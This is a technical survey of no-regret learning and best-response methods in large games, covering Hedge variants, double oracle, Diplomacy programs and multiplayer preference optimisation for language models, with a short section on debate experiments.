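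In the example with alternating payoffs, the best step size for 10,000 rounds is about 0.008, so the average bonus is 120. The two totals never differ by more than half a point, and the chance that the bonuses are close enough for this difference to affect the player's choice is about 0.4%. Otherwise the player sticks to one action and earns a point every other round.

The regret bound involves the same trade-off as Hedge's. The largest of k bonuses is about (ln k)/η, so the bonuses add at most about that much to the regret. One round of payoffs changes the perturbed leader with probability at most about η, so switching adds at most about ηT over T rounds. With η = √(ln k / T), regret is of order √(T ln k). If opponents react to the player's actions, the player should draw new bonuses every round, because opponents could otherwise learn them.

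This method is exactly Hedge if each action's bonus g(a) is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, meaning g(a) = −ln(−ln U) with U uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that action a has the largest ηVₜ(a) + g(a) is then proportional to exp(ηVₜ(a)). An oracle that could include these bonuses in its search would draw an action from Hedge's distribution in a single call.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, call this a smooth optimisation oracle. It doesn't contradict the √k lower bound, because it is a much stronger assumption. Drawing a separate bonus for each of k actions already takes k steps, and independent bonuses can destroy the structure that made the best response easy to find. For example, a shortest-path algorithm can't find the best route if each of the 138 billion routes has its own random bonus, but it can if each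 of the 840 streets has one and a route's bonus is the sum over its streets. Kalai and Vempala's method assigns bonuses to components in this way, but it requires payoffs that add up over a modest number of components.

### Running Hedge exactly on routes

When payoffs add up over components, Hedge itself can also run without listing the actions. A route's total delay is the sum of the delays on its streets, so its weight is the product of the street weights:

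exp(−η · total delay) = product over the route's streets of exp(−η · delay on the street).

*Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, explains how to draw routes from this distribution, and the method goes back to Takimoto and Warmuth (2003), in *Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates*:

1. After each round, multiply every street's weight by exp(−η · its delay in that round).
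2. Give the destination a total of 1. Working backwards, compute each other intersection's total by multiplying the weight of every street that leaves it by the total at the street's far end, and adding up the results.
3. At each intersection, take a street with probability equal to its term in this sum divided by the sum.

Suppose a driver crosses a grid of two by two blocks from the north-west corner to the south-east corner. There are 12 streets and six routes. After the first round, one street has a delay that halves its weight, and all other weights are still 1. The slow street runs south from the middle of the northern edge to the centre. The totals at the nine intersections are:

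| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Centre | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| South | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total at the northern middle intersection, for example, is 1 · 1 for continuing east plus 0.5 · 2 for turning south. At the start, the driver goes east with probability 2/5 and south with probability 3/5. We can check this by listing the routes. Two of the six use the slow street and have weight 0.5, and the other four have weight 1, so the weights add up to 5. The three routes that start by going east have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2.

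On the grid with 20 by 20 blocks, a round takes only a few operations for each of the 840 streets and produces exactly the distribution that Hedge would compute with 138 billion weights.

### Kernelised Hedge

Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, extended the method to other sets of actions. They describe each action by a list of d zeros and ones that records which components it uses. The player keeps one weight b(j) per component j, and the kernel is

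K = sum over all actions of the product of the weights b(j) of the components that the action uses.

Let K₋ⱼ be the same sum with b(j) set to zero, which leaves only the actions that don't use component j. Under Hedge, the player uses component j with probability 1 − K₋ⱼ/K. In the small grid, K is 5 and K₋ⱼ for the slow street is 4, so the driver uses that street with probability 1/5. A round takes d + 1 kernel evaluations, so the method is fast whenever evaluating the kernel is fast.

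The other players also need these probabilities for their own updates. With ten drivers on the large grid, they can compute the exact expected delay on every street with the recursion for link loads from the previous section. This takes roughly 420,000 steps per round, while the game has about 10¹¹¹ joint actions.

The paper's main application is to games such as poker, where players move in turn and see only part of what has happened. For Hedge, an action in these games is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation the player might face. A player with 100 such situations and two moves in each can have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ plans. The kernel can be computed by following the game tree. At each of the player's decisions, the computation adds up the values of the moves, and after each move it multiplies the values of the decisions that might come next. Farina and colleagues showed that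 a full round takes time proportional to the number of moves in the player's part of the tree.

If a plan involves at most q choices with at most A options each, there are at most A^q plans, so Hedge's regret is of order √(T q ln A). Earlier methods that were equally fast per round had regret bounds proportional to q instead of √q. The results for optimistic Hedge carry over because kernelised Hedge produces the same strategies. Ha and Luo point out that their version with adaptive steps also has an efficient kernelised form, since the only additional sum it needs is the kernel. Nobody has yet found an efficient kernelised form for multiplicative optimism.

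The kernel can be hard to compute even when the best response is easy. Suppose an action assigns d workers to d jobs and the payoff is a sum over the assigned pairs. Standard algorithms find the best assignment quickly. Each assignment is a permutation, and Farina and colleagues list permutations among the sets they can handle. But the kernel for permutations is the permanent of a matrix, which no known algorithm computes exactly in polynomial time.

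Component Hedge, by Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen, avoids this sum. It stores the probability of using each component and updates these probabilities with Hedge's multiplicative rule. It then replaces the results with the nearest probabilities that some mixture of valid actions can produce, and draws an action from that mixture. This algorithm is different from Hedge on the full list, so results about Hedge's strategies don't automatically apply to it.

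### Growing a short list of best responses

If payoffs don't add up over components, a player can still work with a short list of promising actions. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games:

1. Give each player a list with one action.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players can use only the actions on their lists.
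3. Ask each player's oracle for a best response, among all k actions, to the opponent's equilibrium strategy.
4. If neither player gains more than ε from these responses, stop. Otherwise, add them to the lists and return to step 2.

Step 4 measures the Nash gap in the full game, so the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium even though the players have seen only a few of their actions. The method must stop because every pass adds at least one new action.

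Unlike in best-response dynamics or fictitious play, players respond to an equilibrium of the restricted game instead of to past play.

Hedge can solve the restricted game in step 2, where the action lists are short. With more than two players or general payoffs, a Nash equilibrium may be hard to compute even in the restricted game, but Hedge can still find an approximate CCE. In step 3, the oracle looks for each player's best fixed action against the others' average play, and step 4 measures the CCE gap in the full game. Luke Marris and colleagues proposed a method of this type in 2021.

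Zhang and Sandholm (2024) write in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that double oracle often needs only tens or hundreds of passes in practice, even in huge games. They also describe games where it does badly. In one, two players each choose a whole number below k. The player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one.

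If both lists contain the numbers from 0 to m, both players choose m in the restricted game. The best response is m + 1, because it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1. Each pass therefore adds one number to each list. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose k − 1. Until they reach it, each could gain the maximum of 2 points by switching. With random starting numbers, the expected number of passes is still proportional to k.

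A game in which each player picks a number by choosing 30 binary digits one at a time is short to describe, but it gives each player about a billion possible numbers, so double oracle can need hundreds of millions of passes. Hedge with equal starting weights would need at most about 400,000 rounds to reach a Nash gap of 0.01 when payoffs range from 0 to 1, because it gives the largest number some weight from the start. However, it would have to update about a billion weights per player in each round.

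Some games are hard to solve exactly but easy to solve approximately. Suppose one player chooses a string of d binary digits and the other tries to guess it. In equilibrium, both players must use all 2ᵈ strings, so an exact solution takes exponentially many passes. But after about 200 passes, both lists contain the same 100 strings. Switching to an unlisted string then raises the first player's chance of winning by only 0.01, however long the strings are.

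Zhang and Sandholm's example shows that double oracle can take exponentially many passes on zero-sum games in the form of a tree. The example requires unlucky choices among equally good equilibria and responses, and it no longer works if players add only responses that improve their payoff by some minimum amount. Other versions of double oracle, which combine parts of different plans, always finish such games in a number of passes polynomial in the size of the tree.

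### When the oracle is a trained program

In many large games, nobody has an exact oracle. Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Each pass trains a new program against the current mixture of opponents and adds it to the list. Zhang and Sandholm mention successful applications of such methods to Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game Stratego, and to the video game StarCraft.

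The stopping test becomes less reliable, though. If training finds no profitable response, the players may be at an equilibrium, or training may have missed a profitable response. The measured gap is therefore only a lower bound on the true gap. In the number-guessing game with 100 listed strings, the measured gap would be zero if training never tried a new string. Training several responses with different methods and starting points gives a better lower bound, but could still miss a profitable response.

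### Games played in sentences

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models, whose actions are texts. One motivation is AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who couldn't easily find the answer alone decides who is right. Debate is meant to let honest arguments win when both sides play well.

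Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a player choosing among all texts of 100 tokens has k = 50,000¹⁰⁰ actions, so ln k is about 1,080. Even a method whose regret depends on k only through ln k may need many rounds. Hedge's bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after about 54,000 rounds.

Chen and colleagues designed a method for such games that keeps both ordinary regret and internal regret at order √(T ln k). Internal regret is the most a player could have gained by replacing one particular action with another every time it was played. They bound both because a player with a huge number of actions can keep internal regret low just by choosing at random, since each action then comes up so rarely that replacing it hardly matters.

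Their player applies follow the perturbed leader to deviations instead of actions. In every round, a smooth oracle finds the best deviation under each of about T · ln(T/δ) random draws of bonuses, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The player then looks for a mixed strategy that stays the same under the average of these deviations. This involves only the actions that appear in the sampled deviations, so the work is polynomial in T and doesn't depend on k apart from the oracle calls. But with 54,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 840,000 oracle calls per round and 45 billion in total.

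### The debate experiment

Chen and colleagues also tested whether adding noise helps in real debates. They drew 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the passage, but the judge could not. GPT-3.5 Turbo played all three roles.

A debate lasted at most five rounds. After each round, the judge estimated the probability that each debater was right and then either asked for more arguments or voted. The experiment compared four versions:

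- **Control.** All models always chose the most likely next token.
- **Noisy feedback.** Each debater saw the judge's probabilities with random noise added, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- **Random wording.** The debaters drew their tokens at random, with a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens slightly more than the model's own probabilities do.
- **Both** kinds of noise together.

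All three noisy versions produced more correct verdicts than the control, but only the combined version's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.045, one-tailed). The combined version also reduced the share of debates without a verdict (p = 0.035). A standard correction for three comparisons would require p below about 0.017, which neither result meets. The sample was also small, and the model was far weaker than current ones.

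Even a clear improvement would barely test the theorem. A smooth oracle adds a separate bonus to every possible text and returns the best one, whereas the debaters either saw noisy scores only for arguments they had already made or worded their arguments more randomly. Nobody measured regret, and five rounds are too few for any of the regret bounds to matter. The improvement could also come from the judge deciding better after seeing more varied arguments.

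### Hidden games

Most texts are useless in a debate, so a player might only have to find the good ones. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) assume that each player has an unknown set R of r good actions. Every action in R has a payoff of at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and every other action has a payoff of at most ρ < 1, so it is strictly dominated. Ordinary Hedge would soon stop playing the dominated actions, but it would have to list them first.

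The method is a variant of double oracle. The player starts with a single action on the list and runs an algorithm with low swap regret on it. For each listed action, an oracle finds the replacement that would have had the highest payoff in the rounds when the player used that action, and the player adds it to the list. A best replacement always belongs to R, so every added action is in R. Swap regret is at most of order √(T r³ ln r), which doesn't depend on k. A second version also runs follow the perturbed leader, which keeps ordinary regret at order √(T ln k) even if there is no hidden set.

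The published proof has a gap because the algorithm adds actions only during the first log T rounds, and the proof doesn't cover the rounds after the last addition. Suppose R contains X and Y, the player starts with X, and X is better until additions stop. If Y's payoff is then 0.5 higher in every round, the first version never adds Y, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Allowing additions in every round would repair the proof, because at most r additions can occur when there is a hidden set. Without a hidden set, limiting the length of the list would keep the computation manageable.

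The bound is useful only for very small hidden sets. For an average swap regret of 0.1, and ignoring constants, it requires about 230,000 rounds with ten good actions and 460 million with 100. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of R as the set of all grammatical sentences, which is vastly larger. The dominance assumption is also strong, since a good argument would have to beat every bad one against every possible reply. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too restrictive in some settings and that nobody has yet tested the method with language models.

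### Could a language model serve as the oracle?

A language model can produce a good reply to an opponent's arguments, but that reply may not be the best possible one. The model is therefore more like the trained programs in policy-space response oracles than an exact oracle.

The bonuses are a bigger obstacle. A program could assign a fixed random bonus to every text by hashing the text, which would make any single bonus easy to look up. But similar texts would have unrelated bonuses, so finding the text with the highest sum of payoff and bonus would require trying an enormous number of them. Sampling tokens at random doesn't solve this either. It is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the model's score for each token and choosing the token with the highest total, but these scores reflect how likely a token is, not how well the finished text would do in the game.

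Training the model on the game's payoffs comes closer to Hedge. Suppose developers adjust a model so that it maximises

expected payoff − (1/η) · KL(new model, current model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over texts. Penalties of this form are common in reinforcement learning for language models. The exact solution multiplies the probability of every text by exp(η × its payoff) and renormalises, which is a step of Hedge.

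The starting weights are then the original model's probabilities instead of being equal. If p₁(b) is the probability that the original model writes text b, the earlier proof gives

regret against b ≤ ln(1/p₁(b))/η + ηT/8.

The bound depends on the probability the original model gives a good text, not on the number of possible texts. If a strong argument of 100 tokens has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴³, reducing average regret against it to 0.1 takes 5,000 rounds instead of 54,000. The regret bound doesn't apply to actual training, which only approximates this update. Training uses a small sample of texts, and changing the model's parameters for those texts also changes the probabilities of all the others.

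## Measured comparisons of the two procedures

Most of the bounds so far describe the worst case, and actual runs may go much better. But few experiments compare best-response dynamics with Hedge directly. Most compare a method related to one with a method related to the other, and the details that distinguish these methods can determine the result.

### Simultaneous best responses in random games

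When all players best-respond at once, play can cycle even in a potential game, as it does in the link game. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) examines how often this happens in randomly drawn games. In its simulations, payoffs follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between the players' payoffs can be set anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 makes the game cooperative.

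With two players, best-response dynamics usually cycle. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in a random two-player potential game with enough actions, the dynamics enter a cycle of length two within ln δ / ln(3/4) rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, the bound is about 16 rounds.

This happens because two players who move simultaneously follow two separate sequences of one-at-a-time best responses. In one, player 1 replies to player 2's starting action, player 2 replies to that in the next round, and they keep alternating. The other begins with player 2's reply to player 1's starting action. Both sequences increase the potential until they stop at a pure equilibrium, but usually not the same one. If they stop at different equilibria (a, b) and (a′, b′), actual play alternates between the mismatched pairs (a, b′) and (a′, b).

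The sequences are short because the chance of stopping rises with each reply. After the first reply, the current payoff is the best of about k payoffs. The next player compares it with about k new ones, so the chance that none is better and the sequence stops is 1/2. Otherwise, the new payoff is the best of about 2k, and the chance of stopping rises to 2/3, then to 3/4.

The players typically get an ordinary payoff at a mismatched pair. A player who always played action a would be at the equilibrium (a, b) in half the rounds. The CCE gap of average play is therefore roughly half the difference between an equilibrium payoff and an ordinary one, and playing more rounds doesn't reduce it. Occasional random departures from the best response would break the cycle.

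The simulations agree with the theorem and extend it to imperfectly correlated payoffs. With 50 actions per player, at least 90% of runs ended in a two-cycle when the correlation was 0.9 or higher. With 500 actions, a correlation of 0.75 was enough.

Simultaneous best responses do much better with three players than with two. In simulations with 50 actions each and highly correlated payoffs, they nearly always reached a pure equilibrium, and for correlations of at least 0.9 they took fewer than 100 rounds. The results were similar with 100 actions and with four players. With three or more players, each reply depends on the latest actions of at least two opponents, so play doesn't split into separate sequences as it does with two. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof for three or more players, and the result doesn't carry over to games like the link game, where identical players all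 react in the same way.

### Best responses against policy gradient

The same paper compares simultaneous best responses with softmax policy gradient, a common method in reinforcement learning and a relative of Hedge. Each player keeps a score for every action and plays actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score). After each round, the score of action a rises by

η · p(a) · (v(a) − v(p)).

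Under Hedge, the increase would be η · v(a). Since subtracting v(p) from every payoff doesn't affect Hedge, the two methods differ only in the factor p(a).

The comparison used 1,000 three-player games with 50 actions per player and correlations of at least 0.85. Best responses converged about a thousand times faster than policy gradient, and between a thousand and ten thousand times faster with 100 actions. They also needed far fewer rounds. In the games with 50 actions, policy gradient reached slightly higher final payoffs, but it often took several thousand rounds to do so, and its average payoff over those rounds was much lower. With 100 actions, best responses had higher final payoffs at the lower correlations.

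Hedge itself would probably have been faster than policy gradient. Suppose one of 50 actions always pays 1 and the others pay 0. With η = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, Hedge plays the good action half the time after 39 rounds, while policy gradient takes about 560. The factor p(a) in policy gradient's update slows learning when a good action starts with a low probability. The number of rounds also depends on how close to a pure equilibrium counts as reaching it, since gradual methods approach it but never reach it exactly.

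Best responses also need much less computation per round: 150 payoff evaluations in these games, compared with 375,000 to compute all expected payoffs exactly. Even if Hedge needed far fewer rounds than policy gradient, this 2,500-fold difference would be hard to offset. However, the players in these games want nearly the same thing, and best-response dynamics should do well under those conditions.

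### Hedge at different step sizes

In *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran five learning methods for 100,000 rounds on two-player games: fictitious play, Hedge, regret matching and two versions of multiplicative weights, one with exponential updates and one with linear updates. They did not include best-response dynamics.

Three of these are Hedge with different step sizes η. The exponential version uses η = 0.5, and fictitious play is the limit as η grows. Li and colleagues confirm that the method they call Hedge performs much like the exponential version when both use η = 0.5.

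The survey gives the step size of its "Hedge" as (ln 2)/T, which can't be right, because no action's weight could then more than double over the T rounds. The actual value seems to be about 0.003, judging by the survey's results on a guessing game. In this game, two players each name a number and the one closer to two-thirds of the average wins, so the lowest number is always best. When one action is best throughout, Hedge's regret per round is about (ln k)/(ηT), where k is the number of actions and η is the step size. The reported gaps of 0.0077, 0.0154 and 0.0231 for 10, 100 and 1,000 actions all fit this formula with η at about 0.003.

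The table shows average Nash gaps in random games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The first number is for the players' average strategies, and the number in brackets is for the last iterate.

| Game | Actions | Hedge, η ≈ 0.003 | Hedge, η = 0.5 | Fictitious play | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 10 | 0.006 (0.12) | 0.002 (0.60) | 0.002 (0.60) | 0.002 (0.33) |
| Zero-sum | 100 | 0.008 (0.06) | 0.005 (0.68) | 0.005 (0.72) | 0.003 (0.13) |
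| Zero-sum | 1,000 | 0.009 (0.03) | 0.009 (0.66) | 0.009 (0.76) | 0.004 (0.06) |
| General-sum | 10 | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.16) | 0.01 (0.17) | 0.01 (0.11) |
| General-sum | 100 | 0.10 (0.16) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.10 (0.16) | 0.08 (0.15) |
| General-sum | 1,000 | 0.10 (0.12) | 0.13 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.14) | 0.11 (0.12) |

In zero-sum games, the average strategies are close to equilibrium at every step size, as the theory predicts, but Hedge's last iterates spiral away from a mixed equilibrium. After 100,000 rounds with large steps, the players are nearly as far from equilibrium as they can get. With small steps, they have drifted much less.

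In the general-sum games, the gaps are harder to interpret. If both players chose uniformly at random among 1,000 actions, every action would have an expected payoff very close to 0.5, because it averages 1,000 independent payoffs. The Nash gap would be about 0.03, which is smaller than any method in the table achieved. But each player would earn only 0.5, whereas a pure equilibrium of such a game typically pays both players more than 0.99. A small Nash gap in a large random game can therefore occur just because all of a player's actions have similar expected payoffs.

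The survey also used GAMUT, a standard collection of test games, many of them from economics. In eight of the nine classes tested, including price competition and wars of attrition, Hedge with η = 0.5 and regret matching both ended with a last-iterate gap of 0.0000 at every size. Li and colleagues attribute this to pure equilibria. In these games, the average strategies were often slightly worse than the last ones because they still included the early rounds. This contradicts the claim in the survey's text that last iterates are always worse.

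The exception was a class of games with random payoffs, in which the correlation between the players' payoffs varies from −1 to 1. With 1,000 actions, the average strategies in these games had gaps of 0.013 to 0.042.

### Fictitious play with up to five players

Ganzfried (2020), in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, compared the two methods in games with two to five players. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind several strong poker programs, runs regret matching separately at every decision in a game tree, so in a game with only one decision per player it is the same as regret matching.

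The table gives average Nash gaps for random games with ten actions per player. Both methods ran for 10,000 rounds, except in the five-player games, where they ran for 1,000. We can estimate the last column from the spread of the random payoffs.

| Players | Regret matching | Fictitious play | Everyone plays uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.012 | about 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.056 | about 0.06 |
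| 4 | 0.083 | 0.067 | about 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.043 | about 0.006 |

Fictitious play had a significantly smaller gap in eight of the nine game sizes with three or more players and tied in the ninth. Regret matching did better in zero-sum games with five or ten actions.

Both methods start from uniform play, which in games with four or five players and ten actions was closer to a Nash equilibrium than where they ended. With more players, each expected payoff averages over more combinations of the opponents' actions, so under uniform play all actions have more similar expected payoffs.

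The choice of measure also favours fictitious play. In Ganzfried's version, each player best-responds to the opponents' average strategies as if the opponents chose independently, and the Nash gap is computed from those same independent averages. Regret matching's guarantee applies to the CCE gap of average joint play, which Ganzfried did not measure.

Ganzfried also tested regret matching and fictitious play on nine classes of five-player games from GAMUT, most of them with three actions per player. Fictitious play did better in six classes and tied in three. The size of the gap depended far more on the game than on the method. Both methods did very well in games with helpful structure, such as congestion games, where the gap was about 0.00003 for regret matching and 0.00002 for fictitious play.

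### Diplomacy with sampled best responses

Neither procedure can run in its exact form in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Players write orders for all their armies and fleets on a map of Europe, then reveal them at the same time. A player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win, which is nearly impossible without help from others. Researchers have mostly studied "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk to one another.

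Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that Diplomacy has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions per turn. The strongest program before theirs was DipNet, a neural network that Philip Paquette and colleagues trained in 2019 to imitate about 150,000 human games. Standard reinforcement learning had not made DipNet significantly stronger.

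Their method replaces the exact best response with a sampled one:

1. Draw some candidate actions for the player from a trained network.
2. Draw some joint actions for the six opponents from their current strategies.
3. Use a second network to estimate how good the position would be after each candidate meets each of these joint actions.
4. Play the candidate with the highest average.

The program tests all candidates against the same draws of the opponents' actions, which reduces the effect of luck on the comparison. It plays many games against itself this way, trains the networks to imitate the results, and repeats the process.

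In the simplest version, players respond to the latest network, much as in simultaneous best-response dynamics. In other versions, which approximate fictitious play, they respond to a randomly chosen earlier network. One of these versions uses the same earlier network for all six opponents, which preserves the correlation between their actions, just as drawing one random round for all players does for average play.

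Anthony and colleagues compared exact and sampled best responses in a game smaller than Diplomacy, a many-player version of Colonel Blotto in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. Repeated exact best responses worked poorly, while sampled ones did much better. Sampling also made fictitious play converge faster. This is probably because random candidates keep players from all choosing the same predictable reply. In Diplomacy, the new programs clearly beat DipNet, but an opponent trained to exploit them could still do so fairly easily.

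### Diplomacy with regret matching and Hedge

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that does a calculation before every move. It first uses a network trained on human games to list likely actions for all seven players, usually five for each unit a player controls. It then runs sampled regret matching on these actions. To evaluate a joint action, it simulates two or three further turns using the network's predictions of human play, then estimates the value of the resulting position.

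At the start of a game, six players have three units each and short lists of 15 actions, while the seventh has four units and a list of 20. One round of sampled regret matching evaluates 110 alternatives, one for each listed action, whereas an exact round would evaluate about 228 million joint actions. SearchBot ran 256 to 4,096 rounds per move, which took 2 to 20 minutes.

SearchBot also counts the latest round twice, as optimistic Hedge does, and gives later rounds more weight. It plays the last iterate instead of the average, because the average may still include bad actions from early rounds. The CCE guarantee for regret matching covers average joint play, so it doesn't explain why playing the last iterate works with seven players.

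In 116 anonymous games against humans on a popular website, SearchBot scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, where an average player would score 14.3%. SearchBot ranked 17th among 901 rated players. Even with only two candidate actions per player, the search was far stronger than the network that supplied those actions.

In 2022, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues replaced regret matching with a form of Hedge anchored to human play. Each player maximises average payoff minus w times the KL divergence from a model of human play, where w sets the strength of the anchor. In the long run, this gives

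p(a) proportional to h(a) · exp(average payoff of a / w),

where h(a) is the probability that a human would choose a. Suppose humans choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.02, but the second pays 0.1 more. At w = 0.05, the player still prefers the first. At w = 0.02, the second is about six times as likely. Jacob and colleagues found that the method predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did, while playing much better.

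Anton Bakhtin and colleagues then used anchored Hedge during training and before each move. Their program, Diplodocus, also allowed for uncertainty about how closely each player follows human habits. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. Later in 2022, Meta's program Cicero combined similar planning with a language model to play the full game, including negotiation. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games.

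The progress from DipNet to Diplodocus doesn't show which update rule works best, because the networks, training data and amount of search also changed. The anchor may have mattered more than the choice between regret matching and Hedge. Many ways of playing Diplomacy can be stable among programs, and a player who expects the wrong one from humans will coordinate badly with them.

### Training language models in a game with several players

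Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, applied a multiplicative-weights update to language models. A player is a model that writes a response to a prompt, and its payoff is the average probability that a judge prefers its response to those of the other players, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In each round, a player's new probability for a response is proportional to

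(geometric mean of the other players' probabilities for it) × exp(η × its average chance of beating their responses).

If all players currently use the same model, the geometric mean is that model's probability, and the update is a step of Hedge. But the main experiments train only one model and use its recent versions as the other players. Training on pairs of the model's responses, ranked by a separate reward model, only approximates the update. Training also ran for only three rounds, far too few for Hedge's regret bound to be useful.

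The base model was Gemma-2-9B, which is small and old by current standards. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, the trained model scored 57.3%, up from 50.2% before training. The best earlier method in the comparison, the no-regret method INPO, scored 56.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the trained model scored 52.3% and INPO scored 48.0%. The lead over INPO on AlpacaEval remained in three repeated runs and with two other judges.

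It is less clear that having more players caused the improvement. The AlpacaEval score rose from 53.3% with one player to 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. But Wu and colleagues classify INPO as a three-player method because it uses both the latest model and the original one as opponents, so the lead over INPO must come from something else, such as the choice of earlier versions and the weights they receive. They tuned these weights by trying several values, while INPO used the settings from its original paper.

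The other baselines were DPO, SimPO and SPPO, which also train on ranked responses. None of the four uses best-response dynamics, which would train the model in each round to beat its latest opponents as often as possible, without keeping it close to earlier versions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether gradual updates are better than best responses for this purpose.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the game. Each player's payoff is an average of win rates against single opponents. If all the others use the equilibrium strategy of the two-player game, that average equals the win rate against that strategy, so playing it too is a best response. The two-player solution is therefore an equilibrium of the larger game, and solving the larger game offers no theoretical advantage. Training against different opponents may still help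 in practice, but it breaks the symmetry that this argument and the convergence guarantee rely on.

Cai and Zheng propose a game whose equilibrium depends on the number of players. A player wins only if a user prefers its response to those of all the other players. Suppose 60% of users prefer response X and 40% prefer Y. With two players, the equilibrium is always to write X. With three players and ties counting as losses, the symmetric equilibrium is to write X with probability 0.55 and Y otherwise. If a model then offers each user two independent responses from this mixture, at least one is as good for the user as a fixed alternative, whether X or Y, 88% of the time. Two responses from the two-player solution would both be X, which is as good as Y for only 60% of users.

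This game is harder to solve by learning. With more than two players, no-regret methods such as Hedge are not generally guaranteed to reach its Nash equilibria. Cai and Zheng show that if all players use the same strategy and update it by projected gradient ascent, any point where the strategy stops changing is a symmetric equilibrium, but they don't show that it always stops changing.
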